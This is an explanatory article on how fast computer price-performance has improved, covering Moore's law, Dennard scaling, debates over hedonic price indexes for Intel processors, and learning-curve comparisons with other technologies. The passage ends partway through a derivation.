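# Limits to improvement in computer price-performance: the slowdown since Moore's law, regression to the mean and the limits of transistor shrinking

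## What price-performance means and why chips used to get cheaper

The price-performance of computers is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, usually measured in operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. Little of that improvement came before the Second World War. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) found perhaps a tenfold gain in efficiency in the century before the war, and then average growth in computer power of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

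From the 1960s on, most of this growth came from shrinking the transistor, the electronic switch that makes up a chip's circuits. Smaller transistors were both cheaper and faster. Some economists and engineers now argue that shrinking brings smaller gains than it used to, so improvement in price-performance has slowed and will slow further. Others point to the chips that run artificial intelligence, whose performance per dollar is still rising rapidly each year.

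Measures of price-performance depend partly on how "performance" and "price" are defined. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations at once. It counts floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and divides them by the chip's price in 2024 dollars. The operations use a 32-bit format, which holds a number to about seven decimal places. AI developers mostly use shorter, faster formats that newer GPUs also support, so the series understates the performance they get per dollar. On the other hand, as Our World in Data notes, the figures are theoretical peaks, and the price leaves out electricity and cooling. For general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run any program on a PC or an ordinary server, researchers more often compare scores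 on a benchmark, a fixed set of real programs that they time.

Sources also state growth in different ways. If price-performance doubles every T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. A tenfold gain takes about 3.32 × T years, because it requires 3.32 doublings. The cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 1 − 2^(−1/T) a year. With a doubling time of two years, price-performance grows by 2^(1/2) − 1, or 41%, a year, a tenfold gain takes 6.6 years, and the cost of a given calculation falls by 29% a year. The 41% and the 29% describe the same progress, but they are easy to confuse because engineers tend to quote the rise in performance and economists the fall in price.

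| Doubling time | Growth per year | Years per tenfold gain | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 3.3 | 50% |
| 1.5 years | 59% | 5.0 | 37% |
| 2 years | 41% | 6.6 | 29% |
| 3 years | 26% | 10.0 | 21% |
| 5 years | 15% | 16.6 | 13% |

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore was running research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made the observation about cost that became Moore's law. In 1965 most of the cost of a chip was in its package, so putting twice as many components into the same package nearly halved the cost of each. Past a certain number, though, so many chips were faulty that the cost per component rose again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the number of components with the lowest cost per component at about 50 per chip and observed that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected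 it to reach 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

The economist Kenneth Flamm (2004) points out in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that Moore thought manufacturers could make the 65,000-component chip without smaller transistors, using the line widths they already had.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, looked at why complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which left a factor of about 100 for what he called "cleverness", meaning circuit and device designs that wasted less of the surface. He saw no reason for the growth in chip area or the thinning of lines to slow. But cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to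 about two years by the end of the decade.

Moore was the first person to forecast a slowdown in Moore's law, but he overestimated it. Memory chips went on to quadruple their capacity every three years. That pace, equivalent to doubling every 18 months, became the popular version of the law. Flamm describes it as the mean of Moore's optimistic forecast and his excessively pessimistic one.

People now use "Moore's law" for at least three things: the number of transistors on a chip, the cost of a transistor, and the speed of a computer. Moore's 1975 version of the law was about the transistor count. The speed version is common in popular writing. The science magazine Cosmos, for example, quotes a website that gives a "simplified version" of the law in which processing power doubles every two years. The three don't necessarily change together. A chip could gain transistors by growing to the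 size of a pizza, in Flamm's example, but each transistor might then cost more. A higher count doesn't guarantee a faster computer either. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, call transistor density a proxy for computing power and list factors that limit a computer however many transistors it has, including the wiring between components and the traffic between processor and memory. It is safest to use "Moore's law" only for the transistor count and to discuss cost and speed separately.

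### From smaller transistors to cheaper ones

An identity connects the size of a transistor to its cost. In the form that Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, gives it:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of good silicon) × (area of silicon ÷ transistor)

"Good" silicon is what remains after the factory discards faulty chips. The identity is true by definition, so the useful question is how its two terms changed.

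The area of a transistor depends on the technology node, the industry's term for a generation of manufacturing equipment. Each new node cut the feature size, the smallest dimension a factory could reliably print, by about 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, the same transistor took up about half the silicon.

The cost of processing a given area of silicon hardly changed over the long run. It rose with each new node, but every so often the industry switched to larger wafers, the discs of silicon from which factories cut chips. This spread the cost of each processing step over more chips. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost per square centimetre, including faulty chips, rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. The share of working chips was also rising, so the cost of a square centimetre of working chips rose more slowly, and he treats it as roughly constant.

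When a node halves the area of a transistor and the cost per area stays flat, the cost of a transistor also halves. Until the mid-1990s a node arrived about every three years, which gives an annual fall of 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or 21%. Then the industry began to coordinate its suppliers through a shared technology roadmap, and nodes arrived every two years, which gives an annual fall of 1 − 0.5^(1/2), or 29%.

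If processing cost per area rises by 40% at a new node, a transistor becomes only 30% cheaper, rather than the 50% it would be with flat costs. If processing cost doubles, the transistor is no cheaper at all. Longer gaps between nodes also slow the decline. With a new node every five years and flat processing costs, the cost of a transistor falls by 13% a year. Processing costs per area stayed flat for some decades, but no law of physics required this, and at Intel the pattern ended after 2002.

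While the regularity lasted, prices fell faster than the identity implies. Flamm found that quality-adjusted prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30% a year from 1974 to 1995, whereas a new node every three years would alone have lowered them by 21% a year. He therefore regards the 20% to 30% annual decline from manufacturing as a minimum. Designers were also packing circuits more tightly and moving more of the computer onto a single chip, and each new generation of transistors was faster.

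### Dennard scaling

A rule from a group at IBM explains the extra speed. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) set out how to shrink a transistor so that it keeps working in the same way. The engineer divides the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulating layers, by some factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by κ. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same.

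Current (I) and capacitance (C), the charge a circuit has to move per volt, both fall by a factor of κ, as voltage (V) does. The time a circuit needs to switch is proportional to V × C ÷ I, so it also falls by a factor of κ. Power is V × I, so it falls by a factor of κ². Area also falls by a factor of κ², so power per unit of area does not change.

Moving forward one node shortens the transistor's dimensions by 30%, so κ is about 1.43. The transistor takes up half the area and uses half the power. Its switching delay is 30% shorter, so the clock that paces the chip can run about 40% faster.

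Dennard and colleagues tested the rule on real devices, with κ equal to 5. After they adjusted the scales by that factor, the small transistor's electrical curves closely matched the large one's. They also reported an exception to the rule, which is that shrinking a transistor does not make it turn off more sharply, so small transistors leak current. In 1974 this mainly worried designers of memory chips, but some thirty years later it was a large part of why the rule failed.

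Constant power per area made chips faster as well as cheaper. If a factory fitted twice as many transistors into a square centimetre, and each switched 40% more often with the same energy per switch, the chip would give off 2.8 times the heat. Under Dennard scaling it gives off no more heat than the old one, so manufacturers could raise the clock rate at every node without better cooling, and existing software ran faster without being rewritten.

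A rough calculation shows how much this added. Twice the transistors at 1.4 times the speed is 2.8 times as much switching from the same area of silicon. If the silicon costs the same, switching per dollar grows by about 41% a year with three-year nodes and 67% with two-year nodes. Cheaper transistors alone would have given 26% and 41%. These are ceilings, because no program keeps every transistor busy, but Nordhaus's 55% does fall between them. (The match is loose, since his period begins before the transistor existed.)

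The industry never followed the recipe exactly. Still, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recall in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that for thirty years designers could count on new technology to rescue their projects. The Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted. That seems right for the period when clock rates were climbing, but it is too strong as a claim about the transistor count alone. Clock rates stalled around 2004, yet by Flamm's account new nodes kept delivering smaller and cheaper transistors for years.

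### Measuring the price of a better chip

Because chips change from year to year, statisticians need a quality-adjusted price index, which separates changes in price from changes in what the buyer gets. The simplest kind, a matched-model index, averages the ratios of new to old prices for products on sale in both periods. This works well if old chips get cheaper when better ones appear, but since about 2010 they mostly have not. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, describe an Intel processor that came out in 2015 at $182. In 2017 Intel replaced it with a faster one, also at $182. A matched-model index never compares the two chips with each other, so it misses the improvement.

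Hedonic regression gets round this by estimating how price varies with each feature. The statistician pools the chips on sale in two neighbouring periods and fits an equation such as

log(price) = a + b₁ × log(cores) + b₂ × log(clock rate) + … + d × (1 in the later period, 0 in the earlier)

The coefficient d measures the price change that the features do not explain, which is the change for a chip of constant quality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses an equation of this type for microprocessors in the official US producer price index. Estimates of d are noisy. For the last two quarters of 2017, Adams and Sawyer estimated d at −0.026, a fall of about 2.6% in one quarter, but the standard error was 0.036, so the data are also consistent with no fall.

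Estimates of how fast chip prices fall can depend heavily on the method used. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel report in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that their preferred hedonic index of microprocessor prices fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index, which then relied on matched models, fell by 8% a year.

### The two views

Flamm is representative of those who think growth in price-performance has slowed for good. He concludes that manufacturing costs are falling much more slowly than before, that chip prices have followed, and that computing will get cheaper much more slowly than it did over the previous fifty years. Others make a similar forecast on statistical grounds, because the past rate was exceptional and exceptional rates tend to fall back towards the average.

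Coyle and Hampton (2023), however, find in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly when the figures include newer types of chip and cloud computing. They also find that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s, so the dispute is over the size of the slowdown and whether it will last. The research organisation Epoch AI measures price-performance for AI chips rather than ordinary processors, dividing the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them.

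Researchers disagree about which machines to count and whether gains from shorter number formats should count as much as other gains. They also disagree about whether price indexes miss improvements in quality or hedonic indexes exaggerate them. The causes are harder to establish. A chip may cost more because it is more expensive to make or because its seller can charge more, and only the first would be a limit of the technology. It is also unclear how much further transistors can shrink, and how much computers can improve without smaller transistors.

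## The slowdown in general-purpose processors and memory

The main benchmarks for general-purpose processors come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of computer companies. Its integer programs include video compression and gene sequence searches, and its floating-point programs include weather prediction and physics simulations. A "speed" score measures how fast a processor finishes one task, while a "rate" score measures how much work it completes when running several copies of a task at once, as a busy server does.

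Flamm used these scores to estimate how much Intel's desktop processors improved each year:

| Period | Integer speed | Floating-point speed | Integer rate | Floating-point rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% | 40% |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | 24% | 25% |

Integer speed doubles in about 18 months when it grows 58% a year, but takes 4.4 years at 17%. Processors became about 5.6 times as fast over the eleven years to 2016 at the slower rate, whereas they would have become about 150 times as fast at the rate of the late 1990s.

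SPEC replaced its benchmark programs in 2000 and again in 2006, which makes the slowdown harder to date. On the 2000 programs, Intel's chips gained 32% a year in integer speed between early 2005 and January 2007. On the 2006 programs, they gained only 17% a year from mid-2005. Some of the drop from 33% to 17% may therefore come from the change of programs. The results within each set are more reliable, and on the 2006 programs growth stayed at about 17% until Flamm's data end in May 2016.

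### The stall in clock speeds

Until 2004, much of the improvement came from faster clocks. Then clock rates stalled, because each increase took disproportionately more power and cheap cooling could no longer remove the heat. For more than a decade, Intel sold no processor faster than 4 GHz (four billion clock cycles a second), and the designs that followed the stall ran at lower rates than their predecessors. IBM used advanced cooling to run a mainframe processor at 5.5 GHz in 2012, but its later mainframe processors ran slower.

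Transistors were still getting smaller and cheaper, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. A program benefits from this only if programmers can divide its work among the cores. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share p of the work can be divided among n cores, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

If 90% of a program's work can be divided among cores, eight cores run it 4.7 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can run it more than ten times as fast.

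Flamm measured the effect of extra cores by regressing the SPEC scores of several hundred Intel processor models on their features. Doubling the number of cores, with other features held constant, raised the integer rate score by about 75% but the integer speed score by only about 5%. The slowdown was therefore milder for servers running many independent jobs than for computers running a single program. But even the rate scores grew less than half as fast after 2005 as in the late 1990s.

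### Prices of processors and memory chips

The US producer price index for microprocessors, the longest official series on their prices, tracks what domestic producers receive for their chips. Flamm calculated that the index fell 50% a year from 1995 to 1999 and 49% a year from 1999 to 2004. The decline then slowed to 11% a year in 2007–2011 and to 3% a year between late 2011 and early 2015. A $400 chip would cost $25 after four years of 50% annual declines and $354 after four years of 3% declines.

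The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing the index in April 2015, apparently over concerns about confidentiality. It never fully documented its method. Flamm believes the index compared prices of matched models on Intel's price lists, but he also found signs that the Bureau had tried several methods over the years.

Partly for this reason, he built his own indexes from the price lists that Intel issued between January 1996 and July 2014. One is a matched-model index and the other a hedonic index, based on clock rate, cores, memory, power use and other features. The annual falls compare with the official index as follows:

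| Period | Flamm's hedonic index | Flamm's matched-model index | Official index |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 – April 2004 | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| April 2004 – January 2006 | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| January 2006 – January 2009 | 35% | 32% | 29% |
| January 2009 – November 2010 | 13% | 6% | 11% |
| November 2010 – July 2014 | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Prices nearly stopped falling when clock rates stalled, then began falling faster in 2006, when Intel replaced its old designs with dual-core ones that did more work per clock tick. In all three indexes, prices barely fell after 2010.

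Memory chips are a useful check because they are more standardised than processors and their quality is easier to compare. Computers use DRAM as working memory and flash for storage that keeps data when the power is off. Flamm collected several price indexes for these chips from the central banks of South Korea and Japan. Korean export prices for DRAM fell 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose 2% a year between 2011 and 2016. For flash, the annual fall shrank from 27% to 13%. The annual fall in the Bank of Japan's index, which covers both types, shrank from 29% to 14%.

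In each of these series, the decline after 2011 was at most half as fast as before. But five years is a short period for judging memory prices, because they depend on market conditions as well as technology. DRAM prices also fell unusually slowly between 1985 and 1995, during a series of trade disputes, and then dropped 46% a year in the late 1990s. Flamm's memory data end in 2016, before the price rises of 2025 and 2026.

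The prices of finished computers also began to fall more slowly. Official US price indexes for desktops and laptops fell by up to 40% a year in the late 1990s, but mostly by 10% to 20% a year in the years before Flamm wrote. Buyers also seem to have noticed that new machines improved less on old ones. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years, rather than every four as they once had.

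### AI Impacts' estimate

In 2017 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether computing was still getting cheaper as fast as usually assumed. It estimated that the price-performance of the cheapest computing was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous 25 years. Annual growth had fallen from 78% to between 15% and 26%.

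The estimate rests on two sets of data. The first consists of theoretical peak speeds and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia's lists of GPUs. AI Impacts judged from a graph that the best available performance per dollar had improved between about threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten. The second is a list of the best-value GPUs kept by PassMark, a company that makes benchmarks, which AI Impacts recovered from archived copies of the web page. It tracked the 95th percentile to avoid outliers at the top of the list. Performance per dollar at that percentile doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold every 12 years.

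These are all GPUs, because AI Impacts found them much cheaper per operation than CPUs, cloud services or supercomputers, so the study is weak evidence about general-purpose processors. But if even the cheapest computing on sale was improving by only 15% to 26% a year, CPUs did not slow down simply because progress had moved to GPUs, at least before 2017.

Grace (2017), who led the group, called the study a "cursed investigation" and described problems with its data. Sources gave conflicting figures for the same machine, and twice what looked like the same benchmark gave substantially different results at different times. The group could not find launch prices for many machines. AI Impacts found errors mainly by noticing results that looked implausible, so the remaining errors probably lean towards what its researchers already believed. The prices they found were also often far below what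 past trends would have predicted, which is odd if progress had slowed. Grace thought that faster growth in the intervening years, or a bad conversion between measures, might explain this.

The comparison with the past is also weak. The four-year figure comes from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which drew on four older datasets. Two of these counted instructions per second, one counted Nordhaus's "standard operations", and only one, a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts itself called dubious, counted floating-point operations as the 2017 study did. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's better long-run series for floating-point operations gives a tenfold gain every 7.7 years since the 1940s. Measured against that, 12 years is still a slowdown, but a much smaller one than the four-year figure implies. The 2017 study also found no slowing within its own period of 2011 to 2017.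 It found slow growth throughout those years, so it can't show when the slowdown began.

### The dispute over Intel's prices

The strongest challenge to the official statistics comes from Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, whose hedonic index fell much faster than the official one. In the 2017 version of their paper, it fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013. According to Flamm, it also fell about 42% a year in 2000–2004 and 46% a year in 2004–2009, so on their measure prices were falling about as fast in 2009–2013 as in the early 2000s.

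Intel largely stopped cutting the prices of its older chips, so matched-model indexes miss most of the improvement in price-performance. Adams and Sawyer report that every processor Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 changed price within a year, but only 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2013 did.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel suggest two reasons why an old chip might keep its list price. Intel may give favoured customers growing discounts that don't appear on the list. Or the list price may be real, in which case few people go on buying the chip, because newer ones offer more for the same money. Either way the list prices of old chips are misleading, so the three economists use only the prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale. They then fit a hedonic equation with a single measure of quality, the SPEC speed score:

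log(price) = a + b × log(SPEC speed) + d × (1 in the later year, 0 in the earlier)

Again, d is the price change at constant quality.

Sawyer and So, two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, tested this equation in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors* (2018). They rebuilt it with Intel's public data for 2009–2013 and got a similar result, a fall of 45% a year. When they replaced the speed score with the rate score, which reflects the number of cores, the fall was 30% a year. With both scores and seven physical features, it was only 9%. The equation with speed alone explained 65% of the variation in price, and the one with all nine measures explained 96%.

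A chip's speed score can leave out features that buyers pay for. Three Intel chips had nearly identical speed scores, 71 to 73, but cost $117, $339 and $999. The cheapest had two cores, while the most expensive had eight and nearly seven times as much fast on-chip memory.

Sawyer and So then tried all 512 combinations of the nine measures. The average result was a fall of 14% a year, and the equation with speed alone gave the steepest fall. The finding of 42% therefore depends on the choice to use speed alone. This doesn't prove the finding wrong, since the 512 equations are not independent and many of them are poor. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel had also found falls of only 12% to 14% a year with equations similar to the one with nine measures. They preferred the benchmark because they think buyers care most about performance.

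Flamm thinks their result is probably due to omitted-variable bias, which arises when an equation leaves out something that affects the outcome and is correlated with what it includes. He argues that even a benchmark that captured everything buyers want would leave out the cost of making a chip, which also affects its price. He simulated a market in which the price of a chip of constant quality fell by $10. An equation that included all the relevant features estimated the fall correctly, but one that included only speed estimated it at $75. Flamm chose the numbers in the simulation, so it shows only that the bias can be large. The tests by Sawyer and So are better evidence that the bias is large for Intel's chips.

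Simple arithmetic can also explain much of the gap. In Sawyer and So's reconstruction, b is about 2.9, so a chip with a 17% higher speed score cost about 58% more. Suppose that each year's chips are 17% faster, as Flamm's benchmark data suggest, and Intel sells them at the previous year's prices. Under the equation, the new chips would be expected to cost 58% more, so unchanged prices count as a 37% fall. Yet the buyer gets only 17% more speed per dollar, so the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 15%. The 37% figure could be the relevant one for someone who wants the fastest possible single chip, but it is far too high for price-performance in the sense of operations per dollar.

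The equations that show little decline also have problems. In the one with nine measures, the coefficient on the speed score is negative, so the equation predicts a lower price for a faster chip if nothing else about it changes. The coefficient on the rate score is positive, but from 2010 on it is too small to offset this. If Intel improved a design so that both scores rose by 10% with the same clock rate and number of cores, the equation would predict a slightly lower price for the new chip, as if its quality had fallen. The equation therefore probably understates how fast the cost of computing fell.

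Flamm's hedonic index has a similar weakness. It gives each family of chip designs its own price level and compares price lists issued only a month or a few months apart. When a new family comes out at the old price, the index treats the improvement as part of that family's price level, so it reflects only changes within families that appear on both lists. Those changes were very small after 2010, when Intel rarely changed a chip's price. This may be why the index ended up so close to his matched-model index.

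A rate between the two extremes is more plausible than either. If chip prices were flat, Flamm's benchmark results imply that the cost of computing fell by about 15% a year for a single integer task and about 20% for many tasks at once. Both declines are well below the pace of the late 1990s but several times the decline in the official index.

Some of the dispute can't be settled with public data, because nobody outside the industry knows what large computer makers pay Intel. If their discounts grew after 2010, actual prices fell faster than list prices did. Flamm looked for evidence of growing discounts in the retail prices of 163 Intel processors between 2000 and 2010. He reasoned that if hidden discounts on ageing chips had grown, retail prices should have started to fall relative to list prices as chips aged. He found no significant change after 2006, but his retail data end in 2010,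 just when Intel's list prices became most rigid.

Flamm also objects to using only first-year prices, since Intel's sales of a chip tend to peak later. The use of first-year prices seems to matter less than the choice of quality measures, because Sawyer and So used the same prices and still found a fall of only 9% a year.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that processor prices were still falling quickly. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes them acknowledging that it was puzzling that computer prices were not falling as quickly. They thought that the official price indexes for computers might also be flawed. A simpler explanation would be that processor prices were falling more slowly than they had estimated.

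### Costs up to 2022, including the cloud

Coyle and Hampton avoid hedonic equations altogether and divide the price of a processor by its SPEC score. They linked the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of the benchmark through machines that had been tested on more than one, and matched the scores to prices from three hardware websites. Their rates are base-10 logarithms, although the tables label them as percentages. Someone who reads "1.4%" there should understand a fall of about 3%. In ordinary percentages, the cost of a given amount of computing on a CPU fell each year by:

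| Benchmark | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer speed | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Integer rate | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Floating-point speed | 30% | 17% | rose 15% |
| Floating-point rate | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Average | 36% | 19% | 3% |

The figures for 2005–2015 support a rate between those proposed by the two sides in the dispute over Intel. The slowdown is also less likely to be an artifact of SPEC changing its programs, since the linked series also slows after 2005.

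The average for 2015–2022 is less reliable. It is low mainly because floating-point speed became more expensive, which Coyle and Hampton think may reflect growing demand for floating-point processors and the chip shortages of the pandemic. Without the floating-point benchmark, the average fall would be about 9% a year. The estimated 5% fall for integer speed is also uncertain enough that the price may not have fallen at all. SPEC scores come mostly from high-end servers, so the results may not hold for ordinary PCs.

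Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s. This fits their performance measurements, in which the rate scores kept rising at about the old pace until 2015. But their cost measurements point to an earlier date, because the annual fall in the cost of computing on a CPU roughly halved after 2005. Adding GPUs hardly changes the cost result, because they make up little of the combined index in its early years.

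Estimates of how fast the combined cost of computing has fallen since 2015 depend on how much weight GPUs get. The cost per operation on GPUs was still falling about 17% a year. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs, so they tried several assumptions. If the GPU share grew from 1% in 2006 to 5% by 2022, the combined cost fell about 4% a year. If it grew to 50%, the cost fell about 17% a year. With weights based on the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, it fell 13% a year. Rapid progress in the combined index is therefore mostly progress in GPUs, and a business whose software runs only on CPUs would not have benefited from it.

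Many businesses now rent their computing from cloud providers, so Coyle and Hampton also tracked the hourly price of two common types of Amazon server in the UK from 2010 to 2022, adjusted for inflation and for the performance of the hardware. The price fell fastest around the end of 2013, when new competitors entered the UK market. It has kept falling since the mid-2010s, but more slowly. Rental prices depend on competition as well as hardware costs, and they can change abruptly. AI Impacts, for example, found that the rate for one large Amazon server on a three-year contract dropped from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017.

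Another benchmark shows a similar trend for CPUs in the 2010s. Adams and Sawyer report that the average PassMark score of Intel processors on sale at $200 to $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 at the end of 2019. That is growth of 11.5% a year, or a doubling every 6.4 years. Chips at $300 to $399 improved at almost the same rate. The comparison needs no hedonic equation because the price range stays fixed. However, it doesn't correct for inflation, and it counts every model equally, regardless of sales.

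Flamm's Intel price indexes end in 2014 and his benchmark results in 2016. The PassMark averages end in 2019, and Coyle and Hampton's estimates in 2022. These series therefore can't show whether processors released between 2023 and 2026 brought faster progress.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now fits separate hedonic equations for desktop, notebook and server processors, each including a performance benchmark, and plans to re-estimate them every quarter. In the Bureau's examples, the quality-adjusted price rises by 0.7% for desktop processors, falls by 3.1% for notebook processors and does not change for server processors. Single estimates like these are weak evidence about the trend, but they suggest that slow price declines are not unique to the old matched-model method.

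## Why an unusually fast rate of improvement may fall back

The slowdown in ordinary processors may have been predictable from how fast they had improved before. Few technologies have become cheaper as fast as computing did, and when one measurement in a group is extreme, the next measurement of the same thing is usually closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If it applies to computing, improvement in price-performance should slow towards the rate of other technologies, and the rates of the late twentieth century were a poor basis for forecasts.

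People tend to remark that an unusually fast rate of improvement may fall back, rather than argue it in detail. Bill Gates, for example, called exponential improvement rare and said "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) quotes him to disagree with him. It compares 62 technologies and finds that many, including beer production, improve exponentially, though more slowly than computers. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* also argues against treating computing as a special case. But the fact that many technologies improve exponentially does not settle whether one that improves exceptionally fast can keep up that rate.

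An unusually fast rate of improvement can fall because part of it was luck. The years on record may happen to include more good ones than usual, and later years won't include as many. The rate can also fall because the technology's underlying rate of improvement falls. Records of many technologies make it possible to estimate the effect of luck, which is small for computing. The case for expecting a slowdown in computing therefore depends mostly on whether underlying rates change over time, which is harder to test.

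### How unusual computing has been

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) provides the best data for a comparison. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they calculated the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of its cost. For transistors this was −0.50, which is a fall of 39% a year (e^(−0.50) ≈ 0.61). At slow rates, the log change and the percentage change are nearly the same.

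| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly log change | Fall in cost per year | Volatility (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 39% | 0.24 |
| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | 36% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | 30% | 0.29 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −0.12 | 11% | 0.10 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 10% | 0.15 |
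| Styrene (a plastics ingredient) | 15 | −0.07 | 7% | 0.05 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | 2% | 0.08 |

The 53 rates fall into two separate groups. DNA sequencing and the four kinds of hardware have rates of −0.36 or faster. The other 48 technologies, most of them chemicals, have rates between about −0.01 and −0.12.

The last column gives the volatility, K, which is the standard deviation of the yearly log changes. Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line in which K equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, and it accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. They had no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations. Either way, the highest rates tend to be the least precisely measured,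 so they should regress the most. Transistors are a partial exception, because their volatility was only 0.24, while the line predicts 0.40 for a technology improving that fast.

### Wright's law

A technology's cost can fall quickly either because producers learn a lot from each unit they make or because they make more units very quickly. Wright's law separates the two. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from his study of aircraft manufacture, that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

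cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

B is a constant, and the percentage, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−w). If w is 0.5, each doubling cuts the cost by 29%. Taking logarithms and comparing one year with the next gives

yearly log change in cost = −w × yearly log growth of cumulative production

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated both factors for 51 of the 53 technologies. The last column shows the cost trend, which they estimated separately, so it may not exactly equal the product of the other two columns.

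| Technology | w | Learning rate | Log growth of cumulative output | Log change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 0.91 | 47% | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| DRAM | 0.68 | 38% | 0.63 | −0.45 |
| Laser diodes | 0.27 | 17% | 0.82 | −0.29 |
| Styrene | 0.59 | 33% | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Solar modules | 0.38 | 23% | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 5% | 0.36 | −0.04 |

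Computing hardware stands out more for its growth in output than for its learning. Of the 51 technologies, the four kinds of hardware had the fastest-growing output, but transistors rank only 13th by w and DRAM 20th. (Some technologies rank above them because of a correction for production before the records began, which raises w for slow-growing products such as milk.) At their actual learning rates, transistors would have become about 9% cheaper each year if their production had grown only as fast as styrene's, and styrene would have become 29% cheaper each year if its production had grown as fast as that of transistors.

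Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, compared whole computers with electricity and motor vehicles and found a less lopsided pattern. They put w at 0.62 for computers, 0.35 for electricity and 0.20 for vehicles. Cumulative computer output, adjusted for quality, grew 39% a year, while electricity use grew 7% and cumulative vehicle output 13%. Computers had both the highest w and the fastest growth, and their prices fell 24% a year, while electricity and vehicle prices fell about 2%.

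Slower growth in production could bring the rate of improvement back down even if the fast rate wasn't due to luck. Log growth of 0.58 means the total number of transistors ever made increased by 79% a year. If that growth slowed to 34% a year, half as fast in logs, the same learning rate would reduce costs by 22% a year instead of 39%. If yearly production stopped growing, cumulative production would take longer and longer to double, and costs would fall more and more slowly.

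But output growth may be partly a result of falling costs. A factory that puts twice as many transistors on each chip doubles its transistor output without selling more chips, and people also buy more computing when it is cheaper. Jovanovic and Rousseau report that price declines came before output growth in their data on computers. Someone who predicts slower cost declines because output will grow more slowly may therefore have the order of events backwards.

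Nordhaus has criticised estimated learning rates on related grounds. As Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, summarise his critique, there is a fundamental statistical problem in separating learning from progress that would have happened anyway. A little algebra shows why this can push the estimates up. Suppose that advances in science lower the log of cost by h every year, however much anyone produces, and learning lowers it by a further w × r, where r is the log growth of cumulative production. A researcher who credits the whole decline to production will estimate the exponent as

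(h + w × r) ÷ r = w + h ÷ r

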